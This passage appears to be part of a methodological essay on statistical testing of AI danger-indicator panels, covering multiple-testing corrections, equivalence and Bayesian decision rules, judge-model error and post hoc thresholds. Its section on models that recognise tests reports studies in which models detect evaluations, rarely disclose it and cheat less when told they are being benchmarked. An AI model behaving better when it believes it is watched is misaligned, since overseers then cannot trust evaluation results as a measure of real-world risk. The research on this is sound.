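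The power target is a good idea, but reaching it on the panel only by loosening the cut-off would cause many false alarms. With 100 runs, 95% power against a true rate of 5% requires a cut-off of 2 bad runs, and eleven indicators would fire at that cut-off. A harmless indicator with a rate of 1% would fire 26% of the time, so 20 of them would produce 5.3 false alarms per panel on average.

Extra runs are a better way to buy power:

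| Runs per indicator | Cut-off | Power at a true rate of 5% | False alarm chance per indicator at 1% | Chance of any false alarm on 20 independent indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 96% | 26% | 99.8% |
| 181 | 5 | 95% | 3.6% | 52% |
| 286 | 9 | 95% | 0.26% | 5% |

The middle row shows what an uncorrected test at 0.05 needs, and the last row shows what a test at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005 needs. The full correction therefore requires 105 more runs per indicator, an increase of 58%. For an automated test, those extra runs are probably a smaller burden than false alarms on half of all harmless panels. A developer who tests a harmless model every month would see about six false alarms a year, and after investigating a few of them, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

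The trade-off is different in the studies Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind, where each data point is a person doing a task and a large study can take months. If researchers can't collect more data and are testing only a few hypotheses, a lenient correction is easier to defend.

Even when both p-values are published, somebody has to write down in advance which one triggers action, because they can lead to different decisions. For example, an indicator with 4 bad runs has a raw p-value of 0.018 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of 0.37, so a worried evaluator can quote the raw value while a release manager quotes the corrected one.

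### Making danger the null

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to stop treating a non-significant result as a sign of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, in which the data must show that an effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. Only the upper limit matters for a danger indicator, so the test reverses the null hypothesis to "the true rate is at least 5%". The p-value is then the chance of getting the observed number of bad runs or fewer if the true rate is exactly 5%.

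| Bad runs | Indicators | p-value, null "at most 1%" | p-value, null "at least 5%" | Verdict with BH at 0.10 on each null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.000071 | 0.87 | flagged |
| 6 | 1 | 0.00053 | 0.77 | flagged |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0034 | 0.62 | flagged |
| 4 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.44 | flagged |
| 3 | 2 | 0.079 | 0.26 | undecided |
| 2 | 3 | 0.264 | 0.12 | undecided |
| 1 | 5 | 0.634 | 0.037 | cleared |
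| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.0059 | cleared |

The ninth-smallest p-value for the reversed null is 0.037, below its BH line of 0.045, and the next is 0.12, above every line. BH therefore clears nine indicators. Six were already flagged, which leaves five undecided.

A false discovery now means clearing an indicator whose true rate is 5% or more. BH at $\alpha = 0.10$ limits the FDR to $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is now the share of dangerous indicators. If two of the 20 are dangerous, the limit is 0.01 rather than 0.10. But the developer doesn't know that share, and because the limit rises with it, protection is weakest for models with many dangerous indicators.

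Two problems from earlier sections also recur, with the roles of dangerous and harmless indicators reversed. An indicator with one bad run passes only because at least seven others have at most one bad run each, so a developer who wants clearances benefits from adding indicators on which no model ever misbehaves. Trade-offs between indicators, such as compliance against refusal, now threaten BH's guarantee when one of the two is dangerous instead of when one is harmless.

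If the developer can't justify positive dependence, the clearances mostly disappear. Even a clean record has a p-value of 0.0059, just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005, so Bonferroni, Holm and BY clear nothing. Planning for 104 runs instead of 100 would have let a clean indicator pass Bonferroni. However, e-BH does better here than it did with the flags. Each e-value is now the likelihood ratio of a 1% rate to a 5% rate, the inverse of the ratio used earlier. A clean record has an e-value of 61.8, which exceeds the rank 4 threshold of 50, so e-BH clears all four clean indicators under arbitrary dependence.

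The two lists also have separate error limits. To keep the FDR across all verdicts at or below 0.10, the developer can run BH at 0.05 on each null. The developer then flags three indicators, clears four and leaves 13 undecided.

The next table shows how often an indicator with a given true rate would end up in each group if the panel's cut-offs stay fixed.

| True rate | Cleared (0 or 1 bad run) | Undecided (2 or 3) | Flagged (4 or more) |
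|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| 2% | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| 3% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| 5% | 4% | 22% | 74% |

A true rate of 2% or 3% is above what the developer tolerates and below what the developer calls dangerous, so neither a flag nor a clearance is an error. With enough data, an indicator can receive both. For example, 30 bad runs in 1,000 would reject both nulls, and the developer would conclude that the rate lies between 1% and 5%.

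### Declaring the whole model safe

A release decision may need a single claim that every indicator is below 5%. To support that claim, every indicator must pass its own test at level α, but no correction for multiple testing is needed. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Roger Berger worked it out in 1982 for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets every standard.

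The null is now that at least one true rate is 5% or more. Suppose it is true, and let $i$ be one of the dangerous indicators. The developer can declare the model safe only if all the p-values are at most α, including that of indicator $i$, so

$$\Pr(P_1 \le \alpha, \dots, P_m \le \alpha) \;\le\; \Pr(P_i \le \alpha) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The bound holds under arbitrary dependence. Each additional indicator makes it harder to declare safety falsely, whereas with flags it added another chance of a false alarm.

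On the panel, the test at 0.10 requires at most one bad run on each indicator, and 11 of the 20 have more, so the developer can't declare this model safe. A harmless model would rarely pass either. If all 20 true rates were exactly 1% and the results were independent, the chance that every indicator had at most one bad run would be 0.2%. With 300 runs per indicator, the test would allow up to 9 bad runs on each, and the same harmless model would pass 98% of the time. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to claim the model is safe, and they can meet it for a harmless model by doing more runs.

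An extra indicator can only make passing harder here, so a developer gains nothing by padding the panel. It can still gain by leaving out an indicator it might fail, so an outside party should choose the indicators.

### Flags that follow from costs

None of these procedures takes the cost of each error as an input. A Bayesian decision rule does. Let $q$ be the probability, given the data, that an indicator's null is true. Flagging the indicator has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

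$$q < \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

Computing $q$ requires a prior, the probability of danger before the test. Suppose for simplicity that each indicator has a true rate of either 1% or 5%, and that the developer gives the dangerous rate a prior probability of 10%. The prior odds of danger are then 1 to 9, and the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio from the e-value section.

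| Bad runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the null is true | Flag if a miss costs more than this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,687 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 6 | 324 | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 62.1 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 43% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 80% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 95.3% | 20.5 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 99.1% | 107 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 99.8% | 556 |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for $q$ is 50% and the same six indicators fire as with BH. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95% and the two indicators with 3 bad runs also fire. Those with 2 bad runs don't fire, because their $q$ is just above 95%.

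About three of the eight flags at 19 to 1 (38%) would be false on average, which an FDR limit of 10% is meant to prevent. A developer who accepts that ratio and the prior should still want all eight. Moving from six flags to eight adds 1.6 expected false alarms and avoids 0.4 expected misses, each of which is as bad as 19 false alarms. A fixed FDR limit doesn't account for this, because it limits the share of flags that are false regardless of how bad a missed danger would be. The ratio can also differ between indicators on the same panel, such as 19 to 1 for nerve agents and 1 to 1 for sycophancy.

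The rule also has an advantage when indicators are dependent, because the total expected loss is still the sum of the indicators' individual expected losses. Each verdict depends only on that indicator's own count and prior, so adding 40 indicators that are certain to be flagged would not change the verdicts on the original 20. This assumes that the losses add up, which is false if the first flag halts the release and later flags cause no further loss.

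The prior is the weak point. The next table shows how many indicators would fire under other priors.

| Prior probability of danger | Flags with equal costs | Flags at 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 8 | 16 |

Even for the six indicators flagged when a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the 10% prior implies that 24% of the flags are false, while BH flags the same six at an FDR of 10%. They differ because a 10% prior predicts fewer than two indicators with 4 or more bad runs, and the panel has six. BH in effect treats the panel as evidence that danger is common. A Bayesian can do the same by choosing the prior that best fits the 20 counts, which is about 39%. With that prior, only 6% of the six flags would be false on average. But dependence can distort this estimate, since an overly severe judge who inflates many counts at once would look just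 like a high prior.

The FDR guarantee also holds whatever the true rates are, while the Bayesian calculation is correct only on average over the prior. A regulator who distrusts a developer's prior therefore has a good reason to prefer FDR control.

### The value judgment in the level

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

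In the panel, with a 10% prior, Bonferroni's cut-off of 5 is the best one only if a false alarm is between 1.3 and 7 times as bad as a missed danger. A developer who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm and still uses Bonferroni is acting against that belief, unless dangers are rarer. With a 1% prior, the same cut-off is best when a missed danger is between 1.6 and 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The level of 0.10 therefore combines a judgment about how bad each error is with a belief about how common dangers are, and nobody can infer either from the level alone.

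Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. An AI evaluator could sensibly do the same by publishing counts, p-values and likelihood ratios and letting a regulator weigh false alarms against missed dangers. But the evaluator would still have to make some value judgments. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these enter well before the final test. In her main example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting more of the doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of false alarms but lowers the risk of missing real tumours. The same trade-off arises when a judge model classifies a partial answer to a question about nerve agents, and whoever writes the model's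 instructions decides which way it leans.

### Models that recognise tests

All the procedures assume that the p-values or e-values are valid. As Sargsyan (2025) writes in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, "No amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value." For danger indicators, the most troubling source of bias is a model that notices the test and behaves differently during it. A p-value that is correct for the rate in tests may then be wrong for the rate in use.

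Recent models often notice that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one AISI test. It did not necessarily conclude that it was. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

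Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses, recognises 80% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of test runs. Adding runs can make the reversed-null test more likely to clear this indicator wrongly. It does so 74% of the time with 100 runs and a cut-off of one bad run, and 99.9% of the time with 300 runs and a cut-off of 9.

It is less clear whether models really behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell about fivefold, from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and the post calls the results very tentative.

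Other interventions give mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it suspected a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The remarks may be a poor measure of whether a model has recognised a test.

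Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models and found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activations. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the written outputs, and the two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts. The ordinary prompts were real user conversations and the test prompts came from benchmarks, so the classifier may partly have detected differences in subject and style. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

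Evaluations can also overstate danger. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions.

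If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a developer can still rely on flags but not on clearances, because the model's rate of dangerous behavior in use is at least as high as in the test. The reverse is true if the model behaves worse in tests. A developer who doesn't know which is the case can't rely on either result.

Evaluators could narrow this down by measuring how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic does not do this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports, based on the model's internal states, that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but it gives little or no estimate of whether the model acted better or worse as a result. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly.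 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of deployed models alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Counts from real use avoid much of the problem, but the developer learns of a danger only after users have encountered it.

### Graders that err

A judge model that is almost always right can still invalidate a test for rare behaviour. Suppose a judge classifies 99% of clean runs and 99% of bad runs correctly. For a harmless indicator with a true rate of 1%, the judge will mark about 2% of runs as bad, and half of those marks will be wrong. The chance of 5 or more marks in 100 runs is then about 5%, instead of the 0.34% given by a binomial distribution with a 1% rate. On a panel of 20 such indicators, Bonferroni at 0.10 would raise at least one false alarm about 64% of the time, even if the judge's errors were independent.

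Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters, so high agreement does not justify treating the judge's scores as human scores.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels for a small random sample to estimate the judge's bias. If the judge gives run $j$ the score $f_j$ and a person gives it the score $y_j$, the corrected average is

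$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } N \text{ runs}} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{n \text{ labelled runs}} (y_j - f_j).$$

The second term is the average difference between the human labels and the judge's. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and rare behaviour needs many more. If the judge errs in 1% of runs, a sample of 25 contains no errors 78% of the time, and the correction is then zero.

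An easier way for the developer to remove false flags is to have people read all the runs that the judge marked as bad, since there are only 47 on the whole panel, and strike out the mistakes. This review would still miss any bad runs among the 1,953 that the judge passed. Because of such misses, AISI describes its own detected cheating rates as lower bounds. Underestimating a rate can't cause a false flag, but it reduces power and can cause a false clearance. If a judge misses 30% of bad runs, a true rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and Bonferroni's chance of catching it drops from 56% to 27%.

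### Thresholds chosen after the results

If the developer picks the tolerated rate after seeing the counts, the error limits no longer hold. Six indicators fire under BH with a tolerated rate of 1%. With 2%, only the indicator with 7 bad runs fires, and with 3% none does. Each choice might look reasonable in a report that did not mention the others. Picking the level after seeing the counts causes the same problem, since BH flags three indicators at 0.05, six at 0.10 and eight at 0.20.

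Closed e-BH lets the developer choose the false discovery rate level after seeing the results, but not change the null. To leave the tolerated rate open, the developer can publish a lower confidence limit for each indicator instead of a verdict. With Bonferroni's threshold, the limits for the top three indicators are about 2.1%, 1.6% and 1.1%. All 20 limits are below the true rates with at least 90% probability, so a reader can compare them with any tolerated rate, even one chosen afterwards. The limits can't prevent someone from deciding that 2% is acceptable because the model scored that badly.

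Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their plans with national AI safety institutes, which would keep dangerous details confidential. Sargsyan, writing about AI systems that generate and test scientific hypotheses, goes further and proposes running model-written code in an environment without the test data. Otherwise, the code might read those data while it is still optimising, which would make the later p-value meaningless. A developer can apply the same idea by keeping the panel's prompts away from everyone who trains the model or tunes its safeguards.

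### Current practice

Most published benchmarks do not use statistical tests, so they have no test results to correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at most 16.0% used tests. The figure is somewhat rough because two reviewers coding the same papers agreed only moderately, but even twice that share would be a minority. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and a model can more easily recognise a test when the task is not realistic.

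Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. An interval can matter because an indicator with no bad runs in 100 has an observed rate of 0% but a 95% upper confidence limit of 3%, three times the rate the panel's developer tolerates.

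Cost-based flags would need even rarer information. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Developers will mostly have to work out $C_{\text{miss}}$ for each indicator from scratch.
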